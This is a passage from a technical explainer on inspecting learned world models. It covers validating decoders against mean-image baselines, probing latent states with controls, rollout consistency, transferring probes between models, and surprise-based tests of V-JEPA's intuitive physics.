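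Bardes and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion decoder whose only input was V-JEPA's predictions for the hidden regions, then pasted its samples into the original video. If a sample fits its surroundings, the information that made it fit must have come through those predictions. The samples did fit, and they showed various objects in various places with consistent motion. In some, an object stayed the same after being partly covered.

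This supports a limited claim. Bardes and colleagues judged a few clips by eye and did not measure how well the samples fitted. V-JEPA's masks cover the same region in every frame, so the predictor received visible content from the whole clip, including its end. It was filling in a missing region, which is easier than forecasting what comes next, and it received no actions as input.

### Measuring the decoder's own error

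To see where a planning agent's model predicted that an object would go, an inspector needs a decoder with known accuracy. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of decoder accuracy. The LePlanner controller proposes a sequence of actions, rolls it through a frozen LeWorldModel, and revises it. Bansal and colleagues trained one decoder for TwoRooms, where an agent moves through a doorway, and another for PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Each decoder takes the same vector that the predictor rolls forward, rather than an earlier output of the encoder, so it can draw both encoded and predicted states.

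Each latent state has 192 numbers, and each decoded frame has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Most of the picture therefore has to come from what the decoder learned about the environment in general. To find out how much comes from the state, Bansal and colleagues compared each decoder with the mean image, a single fixed picture that ignores the state:

| Environment | Test frames | Decoder's squared error | Mean image's squared error | Ratio |
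|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | Split by episode | $5.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.93 \times 10^{-3}$ | 324 |
| PushT | Split by frame | $6.78 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.82 \times 10^{-3}$ | 7.1 |
| PushT | 256 fresh frames | $1.28 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.73 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3.7 |

The TwoRooms decoder also reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 54.8 decibels on held-out episodes. PSNR is a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels more means a tenfold smaller squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a decoder that always drew the mean image would score about 27 decibels in TwoRooms and 23 in PushT. On the same scale, the PushT decoder's error on fresh frames corresponds to about 29 decibels.

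The two PushT rows show why the test frames must come from other episodes. Neighbouring frames in an episode are nearly identical, so splitting the data frame by frame puts near-copies of the test frames into the training set. That probably explains why the decoder's advantage fell by almost half on fresh frames. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the PushT decoder can locate the block and the pusher, but nobody should treat its blur as evidence about the world model.

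A ratio can be good even when the reconstruction is missing a ball or other small object, so the inspector should measure the error on any such object separately.

The next check uses three rows of images: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. As with models that have their own decoder, the first step is to compare the real frames with their encoded and decoded versions.

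In one TwoRooms episode, the first two rows of images matched throughout. In the third, the imagined agent got stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway. The squared distance between the predicted and the encoded real latent states was 0.101 after the first block of five actions and at least 1.85 from the second block onward, though the later blocks were incomplete, so their values are not strictly comparable. The imagined agent's stopping at the wall contradicts Bansal and colleagues' explanation of the failure, which is that a smooth predictor crosses walls when it should not. The decoded frames show that the prediction went wrong at the wall, but they do not show why.

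In PushT, the second row was already blurred, so the inspector learned nothing new from blur in the third. The T-shaped block's position and angle stayed close to the real ones, and the latent distance grew slowly from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks.

For TwoRooms, Bansal and colleagues chose which trials to show by a fixed rule before looking at any pictures. This is worth copying, because it is easy to pick a rollout that looks convincing.

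### Objects that the state left out

A probe provides a check that doesn't depend on drawing anything. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on their LeWAM, a different network from Fu and colleagues' model of the same name. They added moving distractors that had no effect on the task to the training scenes. In PushT, these were a dot following a looping curve and a bar sliding along the top edge. In Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object, they were two wobbling grey boxes larger than the object.

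After training, Hegde and colleagues froze the model and fitted a plain convolutional decoder. They gave the model three real frames and let it imagine five more under the recorded actions. In PushT, the decoded frames consistently showed the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. The blur also appeared in the three real frames, so the transition model wasn't its only source. The distractors were almost completely absent from the imagined frames.

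The probe results agree with the pictures. Hegde and colleagues scored the probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the distractors in PushT, $R^2$ was 0.00 with LeWAM and 0.79 with a comparison model that learned by reconstruction. For the variables that matter to the task, LeWAM scored 0.81. The dot was therefore missing from LeWAM's state as well as from the picture, and nothing in the training objective had required the state to keep it.

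Lift is more awkward, because some decoded frames did show a distractor box, though in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues attribute this to the decoder hallucinating, and the probe result supports them, since $R^2$ for the boxes was again 0.00. A regression decoder is supposed to blur what it can't predict, but it can still invent an object that is usually in about the same place. If a box stays near one spot in most training frames, the average frame contains a box there, whereas a dot that travels all over the picture averages out to almost nothing.

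These linear probes can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The nonlinear decoder couldn't place the boxes either, so here the two methods compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. An object that appears in the decoder's picture but not in the probe's results needs a further test, such as checking whether its drawn position follows its real position across many frames.

### Pictures of plans and subgoals

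A validated decoder can also show intermediate steps of planning, including which revisions change the plan. LePlanner revises its first plan three times before acting, and Bansal and colleagues decoded the imagined end state after each revision. In a TwoRooms example, the imagined agent moved visibly closer to the goal, and the latent distance to the goal fell from 1.30 to 1.19, 0.34 and then 0.19 over the three revisions. In PushT, nearly all the improvement came with the first revision.

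Barbeau and colleagues decoded a different part of planning, the subgoals. Their agent, LAGO, receives an instruction such as "Reach the bottom-right corner" and predicts latent subgoals between the present state and the finished task. A planner then searches for actions whose rollout passes close to them. A decoded subgoal shows what the planner is aiming for, but the transition model may predict that the chosen actions lead somewhere else. To understand the choice, an inspector needs to decode both the subgoals and the predicted states, and label which is which.

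Barbeau and colleagues show decoded subgoals only as examples, which can't show how often subgoals are bad. The success rates are more informative. In Kingdom, a grid world with deadly water tiles, LAGO reached 39% of goals that were 14 steps away. The same model reached 76% when it used points on the true shortest path as subgoals instead. Many of its predicted subgoals at that distance must therefore have been poor guides, even if a few look reasonable when decoded.

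Good reconstructions don't show that a state is useful for planning either. Barbeau and colleagues tested planning with the LeWorldModel whose TwoRooms reconstructions improved during decoder training. They made the test hard on purpose, with distant goals and a planning horizon of ten steps. The model reached the goal in only 20% of trials at the shortest distance and never at the four longer ones, even though its state contained enough information to reconstruct the scene.

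### Why predicted states are harder to draw

Bansal and colleagues attribute any difference between the decoded rollout and the re-encoded frames to the world model. This assumes that the decoder is as reliable on predicted states as on encoded ones, but it was trained on encoded states, and the table reports its errors only on encoded frames. Even the best possible predictor can produce states that differ from anything the encoder produces.

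The reason lies in the training loss. When the next state is uncertain, a deterministic predictor still has to output a single vector. With squared error, as in LeWorldModel, the best output is the mean of the possible next states. With absolute error, as in V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, it is the median, which Bardes and colleagues derive for a one-dimensional representation:

$$
\hat z^{*}_{\text{squared}} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t\big], \qquad \hat z^{*}_{\text{absolute}} = \operatorname{median}\big[z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t\big]
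$$

Suppose one number in the latent state encodes a ball's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Suppose also that the ball will be at the left edge with probability 0.6 and at the right edge with probability 0.4. The mean is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 1 = -0.2$. A decoder that has learned to draw balls in every position will turn this into a sharp ball near the centre, where the ball will not be. The median is −1, which gives a sharp ball at the left edge and doesn't show the 40% chance that the ball ends up on the right.

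Real latent states spread information such as the ball's position over many numbers, so the result will be less tidy. The example still shows that blur is an unreliable sign of uncertainty here, because the averaging happens in the latent space, before decoding. Drawing many samples from a diffusion decoder doesn't help. Every sample will show the ball near the centre, so anyone who trusts what the samples share will wrongly conclude that the state encodes a definite position.

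A second difficulty is that errors build up over a rollout and can move the state into regions where the decoder was not trained. Its output there is unpredictable, and may well resemble a familiar frame because it has only learned to produce familiar frames.

Planners can make this worse by selecting for it. When Hegde and colleagues let planners search over raw actions, success fell to between 3% and 8% for every model they tested. They conclude that the planners found actions that exploited errors in the predicted dynamics. The paper's decoded rollouts, however, used actions from human demonstrations, so they don't show the states predicted for the planners' actions, which an inspector would most want to see.

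Training the decoder on predicted states, as Bardes and colleagues did, removes the mismatch but introduces another distortion. If a predictor always places a block five pixels too far left, a decoder trained to match the real frames will learn to move it back. The picture will then look more accurate than the state that the planner compared with its goal. A decoder trained on encoded states would show the block too far left, which is effectively where a planner that measures latent distances treats it as being. Where possible, an inspector should train both decoders and distrust any detail on which they differ.

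Two checks take less work. One is to print the latent distance between the predicted state and the encoded real one under each pair of pictures, as Bansal and colleagues do. If the distance is large but the pictures match, the decoded pictures fail to show an error, and if the distance is small but the pictures differ, they probably make an error look larger than it is. The other is to add noise about as large as the predictor's typical one-step error to encoded states and decode them again. If objects move or disappear, the same changes in a decoded rollout are not evidence that the model predicted them.

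## Probing a latent state for named variables

A decoded frame mixes information in the latent state with what the decoder learned about typical frames. A probe predicts only one named variable from the latent state, such as a ball's horizontal position, and the inspector measures the probe's accuracy on frames not used to train it.

### Fitting a probe and choosing controls

The inspector first needs frames with a known value $y_i$ for the variable. Simulators supply these values directly, and for Atari games they are in the console's memory. The inspector then freezes the world model, runs it over the frames and stores the latent state $z_i$ for each one. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

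$$
(w, b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top z_i - b\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2
$$

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. To score either kind by five-fold cross-validation, the inspector divides the frames into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. The usual score is

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},
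$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average label. A probe that does worse than always guessing the average gets a negative score. The square root of $1 - R^2$ is the typical error as a fraction of the variable's own spread. Each part should contain whole episodes, since splitting by frame can inflate a probe's score as it did the accuracy of LePlanner's PushT decoder.

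A high probe score needs to be compared with controls. If a probe on the raw pixels scores as well, the variable was already easy to read before the model processed the image. If a probe on the same network with random weights scores as well, training did not make the variable easier to read. Shuffling the labels among the frames shows what a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the latent states.

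When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, the state contains the variable in a form that no weighted sum can extract. For example, a state that stores the sine and cosine of a pole's angle determines the angle, but no weighted sum of the two gives the angle over a full turn. The agent may still be able to use such a variable, since policies are usually nonlinear networks too. The nonlinear probe has to be small, however, because a large one could compute the variable itself, just as a large enough network can locate a ball from raw pixels without any world model.

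### IRIS and DIAMOND on two Atari games

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, followed this procedure with IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game and probed every layer of both models. These are the Breakout scores, with the best layer for each model:

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
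| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The near-perfect paddle scores are weak evidence about what either model has learned, because probes on raw pixels score just as well. A comparison with only the random network would not have shown this, because its paddle score is −1.14.

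The ball's scores are more informative. A linear $R^2$ of 0.85 means a typical error of 39% of the variable's standard deviation, or about 11% of the ball's range if its positions are evenly distributed. The vertical score of 0.58 means a typical error of about 19% of the range, which is too coarse to tell whether the ball is about to hit the paddle.

The pixel probe's score of −1.31 makes the models look better than they are. The ball is visible in the image, but a 64 by 64 colour frame has 12,288 numbers and each fold has only 8,000 training frames, so a linear probe on pixels can fit accidental patterns that fail on new frames. Overfitting probably also explains why shuffled labels score about −0.5 instead of 0. The comparison does show that both models encode the ball's position in a form that a linear probe can learn from a few thousand examples. Zhang does not say whether the folds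 kept neighbouring frames together, so the true scores may be somewhat lower.

The ball's horizontal position can also be read early in the network. A probe on IRIS's image tokenizer, which makes no predictions, already scores 0.83, and a probe on the transformer scores only 0.02 higher. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time. Testing whether the transformer handles time would require a label that can't be read off a single frame, such as the ball's velocity.

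In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score peaks at the narrowest layer. At one later stage, the linear probe scores −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scores 0.91. The table doesn't show this gap because it compares the best layer for each probe, so the inspector should compare the two probes layer by layer.

Both models did better on Pong, with linear probe scores for the ball of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to the simpler picture, which has no bricks. Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probe directions and found that its predictions changed, which Zhang could not have learned from probe scores alone.

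### States the model predicted

All of these scores describe states that the model computed after seeing the frame, so they could be perfect even in a model that predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built such a case in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* using CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They gave a planner the exact physical state as its latent state and added noise only to the transitions. Probes on the encoded states still scored $R^2 = 1$ while the planner's reward fell.

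To find out what an agent expects, an inspector therefore has to probe imagined states and compare the results with what later happened. The inspector can fit the probe on encoded states and apply it unchanged to predicted ones, which tests whether the transition model keeps the variable in the same form. Alternatively, the inspector can fit a new probe on the predicted states, which tests whether they contain the information in any form. A new probe, like a decoder, can learn to correct a consistent error in the predictions.

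In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the second method to RepresentNav, their robot navigation model. Before each action, the model generates four latent states that predict the scene from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds ahead. After training, the researchers froze the model and fitted small decoders to read depth, object types and occupied space from the first of these states, although none of the training losses had included occupied space. They scored the occupied-space predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the prediction and the truth both mark as occupied, divided by the volume that either marks.

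| State that the decoder reads | Occupancy IoU |
|---|---|
| RepresentNav's predicted state | 34.81% |
| RepresentNav's encoding of the real future frames | 35.95% |
| Best of four pretrained encoders, given the real future frames | 29.79% |
| Same rollout, trained without the prediction loss or its regulariser | 31.37% |
| Same rollout, trained with the prediction loss but no regulariser | 30.99% |

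Chen and colleagues emphasise that the predicted state beats pretrained encoders that receive the real future, but so does the rollout trained without a prediction loss. That rollout, at 31.37%, is the better baseline because it has the same inputs as the full model, and a scene changes so little in 0.4 seconds that a decoder can recover much of the future layout from information about the present. Training the rollout to predict adds 3.4 points, closing about three quarters of the gap to the encoding of the real future. The gain depends on the regulariser, a penalty that prevents collapse, since the prediction loss alone did slightly worse than no loss at all.

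### A definition of a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turned the requirement that predicted and encoded states agree into a definition. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $f$ the true transition, $\hat f$ the learned one, and $r$ the map from a true state to the latent state that the model gives it. The model is faithful if

$$
\hat f\big(r(s), a\big) = r\big(f(s, a)\big) \ \text{ for all } s, a, \qquad \text{and } r \text{ is injective.}
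$$

The first condition, consistent dynamics, requires that letting the world take a step and then encoding the result gives the same latent state as encoding first and letting the model take the step. The second condition requires that no two true states share a latent state, so that the model loses no information about the environment. This is demanding, since a JEPA that drops a distractor by design fails it whenever the distractor counts as part of the environment's state.

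Their measure of the first condition is latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start a rollout at the beginning of each test episode, apply the recorded actions for $H$ steps, and compare the predicted state with the encoded one across episodes:

$$
\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(z_H,\ \hat z_H\big)
$$

For one step, the first measure is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared surprise to the variance of the latent states. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, but so would a model whose latent state recorded only the colour of the background, provided the colour stayed constant. The second measure is therefore a set of nonlinear probes for the true state. Good probe scores support the second condition but do not prove it.

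Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole and two other simple control tasks. They trained each model both on the simulator's physical state and on images. The velocity column below gives the probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled labels.

| Model (CartPole) | LRC after 10 steps, from physical state | LRC after 10 steps, from images | Velocity error, from images |
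|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 10.2% |

The three image-trained models encode velocity about equally well, so the probes alone would have missed the main difference between them, which is the enormous gap in the quality of their rollouts. Rewards don't reveal this gap either. Across the three tasks, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards from images despite poor rollouts, possibly because their policy and value networks compensate for errors in the transition model. LeWorldModel had the best rollouts in the table, but planning with it earned a reward of only 151 from images, compared with 757 from the physical state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the rollouts remain useful.

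Velocity was harder to recover than position because a single image doesn't show it. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocity at the start of the rollout raised its LRC after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%.

They conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That fits the image-trained models well, but the LeWorldModel variant that received the physical state is nearly an exception, with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps. A low LRC can also have causes other than inaccurate transitions. In another of their constructed cases, the transitions were exact and only the encoder was noisy, but LRC collapsed as the encoder's errors grew over the rollout, although probe scores stayed high. All three tasks are deterministic, and in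 a game with random opponents even a perfect model would score below 100%.

### Moving a probe to another model

A probe fitted to one JEPA may fail on a second JEPA with the same architecture and data, even if both predict equally well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, trace this to the training loss. Take an encoder $f$ and predictor $p$ with zero prediction error, and any invertible matrix $A$. The pair

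$$
f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\, p(A^{-1} z)
$$

also has zero error, because the new predictor undoes the change, predicts as before and applies the change again. Nothing in the prediction loss favours one version over the other. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty narrows the choice to rotations and reflections, but that still leaves infinitely many.

Suppose one model stores a ball's horizontal position in its first number and its vertical position in its second, and another model has the same state rotated by 90 degrees. A probe that reads the first number will then report the vertical position, possibly with its sign reversed. To carry a linear probe $a$ across, the inspector shows both models the same scenes and fits the matrix $W$ that best maps the first model's states to the second's:

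$$
z^{(2)} \approx W z^{(1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^\top z^{(1)} \approx \big(W^{-\top} a\big)^\top z^{(2)}
$$

The new probe is $W^{-\top}a$, and it needs no new labels. It works only if the two models differ by a linear map, which zero prediction error allows but does not guarantee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs of image encoders trained separately. For toy objects seen from angles 160 degrees apart, the map explained 89% of the variance in held-out states. When the pixels were shuffled, which destroys the objects, the figure was still 62%, so much of the agreement has little to do with recognising the scene. For ImageNet photographs, the paper reports 87% in one comparison and 49% in another. These encoders also did not model actions. If labels are available, fitting a fresh probe to a retrained agent is safer.

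### When a linear probe has to work

LeJEPA is the training recipe behind LeWorldModel. It pulls together the latent states of two related views, such as neighbouring frames, while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the variables of the world up to a rotation, so a linear probe can read each one.

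Their theorem assumes that the world has $N$ independent variables $z$ with a standard Gaussian distribution, which drift from one view to the next according to

$$
z'_i = \rho\, z_i + \varepsilon_i \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \qquad (i = 1, \dots, N).
$$

Here $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian. An unknown process turns $z$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state $h(z)$, also with $N$ numbers. If these latent states have a standard Gaussian distribution, then

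$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2 \ \ge\ 2(1-\rho)N,
$$

and the loss reaches this minimum only if $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

The proof splits each number in the latent state into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of its variance. A part of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$ between the two views, so the total correlation is

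$$
w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \ \le\ \rho.
$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Any nonlinear distortion therefore raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse result that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal encoder of this kind is linear. They also show that small departures from the optimum cause only small errors in the recovered variables.

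They tested the result on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. In one condition, they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, which covers the arm's positions evenly in all directions around the centre. The linear fit between angles and latent states reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 when successive views were similar. In the other, the angles came from 10,000 episodes of an agent pursuing goals, and $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5.

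That second figure measures how well the angles predict the latent state. A probe instead predicts the angles from the latent state, and those results were better. With frames eight steps apart, linear probes recovered the two angles with $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78. With consecutive frames, they recovered the first angle with $R^2$ of 0.71 and failed to recover the second. The goal-directed data violated several assumptions. The angles weren't Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. We can't tell from the experiment which of these made the results worse, but data from real agents will usually have similar problems. The theorem also doesn't account for actions. A linear probe may well succeed on a trained agent, as Zhang's did, but this has to be tested each time.

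### Finding variables without labels

Even when the theorem holds, each number in the latent state can be a mixture of every variable in the world. The Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation, so no analysis of the latent states' distribution can undo the mixing. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, look instead at which parts of the observation each variable affects. If one variable moves a cup and another moves a knife, each changes its own set of pixels. After a rotation that mixes them, both latent numbers affect both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation $R$ that leaves the fewest dependencies between latent numbers and observed ones,

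$$
\min_{R}\ \left\lVert \frac{\partial x}{\partial \tilde z} \right\rVert_0, \qquad \tilde z = R\,h(z),
$$

where the double bars count the entries that aren't always zero. In practice, the method estimates the dependencies by local regressions and minimises their total size, which is easier than counting. It leaves the world model frozen and needs no labels.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values and a technical condition rules out exact cancellations. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects the whole image. A ball's horizontal and vertical positions would be a hard case, since both can affect every pixel the ball can reach. On simulated and rendered scenes, the method matched a rotation fitted with the true labels, but Zheng and colleagues have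 not tried it on a physical robot. Someone still has to work out what each recovered number stands for.

A sparse autoencoder makes weaker assumptions about the world. It rewrites each latent state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$
u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b), \qquad \min\ \lVert z - W_d u \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1
$$

The first term keeps the rewritten state close to the original, and the second pushes most entries of $u$ to zero. The inspector then looks at the frames in which one entry is large and guesses what they have in common. This method suits features that are usually absent, such as lava in view. A continuous variable like position is likely to be spread over many entries, each covering part of the range. The guesses need testing on new frames, because a few striking examples can suggest a meaning that doesn't hold in general.

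Discrete symbols compress the state much further. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, froze V-JEPA 2 and learned a codebook of eight vectors $e_1, \dots, e_8$ from its latent states, then replaced each state with the number of the nearest one:

$$
s = \arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert_2
$$

Liu compared how often each symbol occurred in videos of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing. The differences were statistically significant in all three comparisons ($p < 10^{-4}$), but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. Liu divides this by 3 bits, the most that eight symbols could carry, to get 1.2% to 3.9%. Telling two actions apart takes only one bit, so a fairer figure is 4% to 12% of the information needed, which is still small.

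Liu reads the weak separation as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions through a shared physical core, but eight symbols may also be too few to separate them. The symbols could also reflect differences in background and colour between videos of two actions. Freezing the encoder prevents it from adapting to the codebook, but neither that nor Liu's baseline of Gaussian noise rules out this possibility. A codebook learned from the raw pixels would test it.

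## Testing a video model for knowledge of objects and physics

The violation-of-expectation method tests whether a video model predicts, for example, that a ball will still exist after it rolls behind a screen. A probe that locates the ball in a latent state while it is visible doesn't test this. Researchers show the model two clips that match except for one event, which is possible in one clip and impossible in the other. The ball might roll out from behind the screen in the first clip and never reappear in the second. If surprise is higher for the impossible clip in most such pairs, the model's predictions are sensitive to that kind of event. Surprise is computed from the frozen model's own predictions, so there is no probe to train.

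### From infants to neural networks

Psychologists developed the method for infants, who can't describe what they expect. If an infant looks longer at an impossible display than at a matched possible one, psychologists take this as evidence that the infant understands the principle the impossible display violates. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman used the method in 1985 to study whether five-month-olds understand that hidden objects persist.

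Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, applied the violation-of-expectation method to a neural network. They replaced looking time with the KL divergence between the network's prior and posterior (its distributions before and after a new frame). Earlier research had found that this kind of divergence predicts how long people look at something. Like DreamerV3, their network has a prior and a posterior at every step, though it is not a Dreamer model.

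Piloto and colleagues tested five principles with simulated scenes. In one scene, a plank falls onto a cube. In the possible clip, the plank comes to rest on the cube. In the impossible clip, it ends up flat on the floor, as if the cube had vanished. A model might find a flat plank surprising just because it had rarely seen one, so the training videos also included planks falling onto an empty floor. Other test pairs began with an empty floor. In those, the flat plank was the possible ending, and the impossible clip ended with the plank propped up by an object that had appeared from nowhere. Since each ending was possible in some pairs and impossible in others, one ending being harder to predict can't explain a positive result.

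Average surprise was higher for the impossible clips in all five cases when networks were trained on one principle at a time. When a single network was trained on all five principles, this held for every principle except containment, the principle that an object stays inside a container when the container moves. Piloto and colleagues also decoded the prior, and in frames where the cube had vanished, the decoded prediction still showed part of it sticking out above the plank.

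### Computing surprise

For a Dreamer-type model, the same measure is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the dynamics predictor's:

$$
S_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}
$$

The sum on the right covers the options of one discrete choice in $z_t$, and the total adds these sums across all the choices. Suppose one choice records whether a ball is visible just after it should have passed a screen, and the prior gives "visible" a probability of 0.9. In the possible clip, the encoder receives a frame showing the ball and raises the probability to 0.99, so surprise is 0.07 nats. In the impossible clip, the encoder lowers it to 0.01, and surprise is 2.22 nats. This raw divergence suits the test better than DreamerV3's training loss, whose 1-nat floor would hide smaller differences.

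A JEPA outputs a single vector instead of a distribution, so surprise is a distance. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define it for a window of a video $V$ that starts at frame $t$:

$$
S_t = \big\lVert\, p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g_\psi\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big) \,\big\rVert_1
$$

Here $f_\theta$ encodes the first $C$ frames, and $p_\phi$ predicts the latent states of the next $M$ frames. The target encoder $g_\psi$ processes the whole window, but only its output for those $M$ frames enters the comparison. The window slides along the clip, and the clip's score is either the average or the maximum of the $S_t$ values. These invented scores show why the choice matters:

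| Clip | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball reappears | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ball vanishes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Possible clip of a crowded scene | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Both scores rank the first two clips correctly. But if an inspector judges each clip without its partner, the average makes the crowded scene look more suspicious than the vanishing ball. The maximum avoids this error because it depends only on the most surprising moment.

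Real differences are much smaller. On clips that test object permanence, Garrido and colleagues measured an average surprise of about 0.56. Surprise was on average 0.0078, or 1.4%, higher for impossible clips than for their possible partners. This difference is detectable only because the two clips in each pair are otherwise the same.

### What V-JEPA's surprise responds to

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired clips. IntPhys and GRASP contain simulated scenes, and InfLevel-lab contains films of real objects. V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel-lab pairs. Guessing would get 50% on each set. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. The language models were tested differently, by asking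 them to name the impossible clip in words.

The results by principle come from five smaller V-JEPA models, which is why their IntPhys scores are below 98%. These are the cases in which they clearly beat 20 untrained networks:

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity (objects don't teleport) | 86.3% | 51.2% |
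| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Untrained networks would score 50% on GRASP if its pairs were perfectly matched, but they don't. V-JEPA's 98.1% for support is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it is still far above the baseline.

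V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or for gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. It may have failed the InfLevel-lab tests because it processes only three or four seconds at a time, and each of those tests depends on an earlier film that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. For solidity and collision, Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is too rare in the training videos. They chose the number of context frames separately for each principle to maximise accuracy, so the scores are the best the model can do.

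They argue that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys, and one trained on only 128 hours of unique video stayed above 70% on every principle in that benchmark. These results are good evidence that a network can pass IntPhys without a built-in notion of objects, but they don't establish how much physics it needs to pass.

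Performance also drops sharply without the pairs. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA model got only 0.3% of the object-permanence pairs wrong. When it had to separate possible from impossible clips one at a time, its error was 19% with maximum surprise and 38% with average surprise. (This error is 1 minus the AUROC, so guessing gives 50%.) People had an error of 24%. When an object teleported behind a screen, the model's error was 44% and people's was 47%, both close to guessing. An agent in use has no matched clip to compare with a strange event, so the single-clip figures better indicate whether surprise could serve as an alarm.

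### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* describes a harder benchmark of 1,416 clips, with realistic lighting, textured objects and, in many scenes, a moving camera. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, which is the principle that objects keep their shape and structure.

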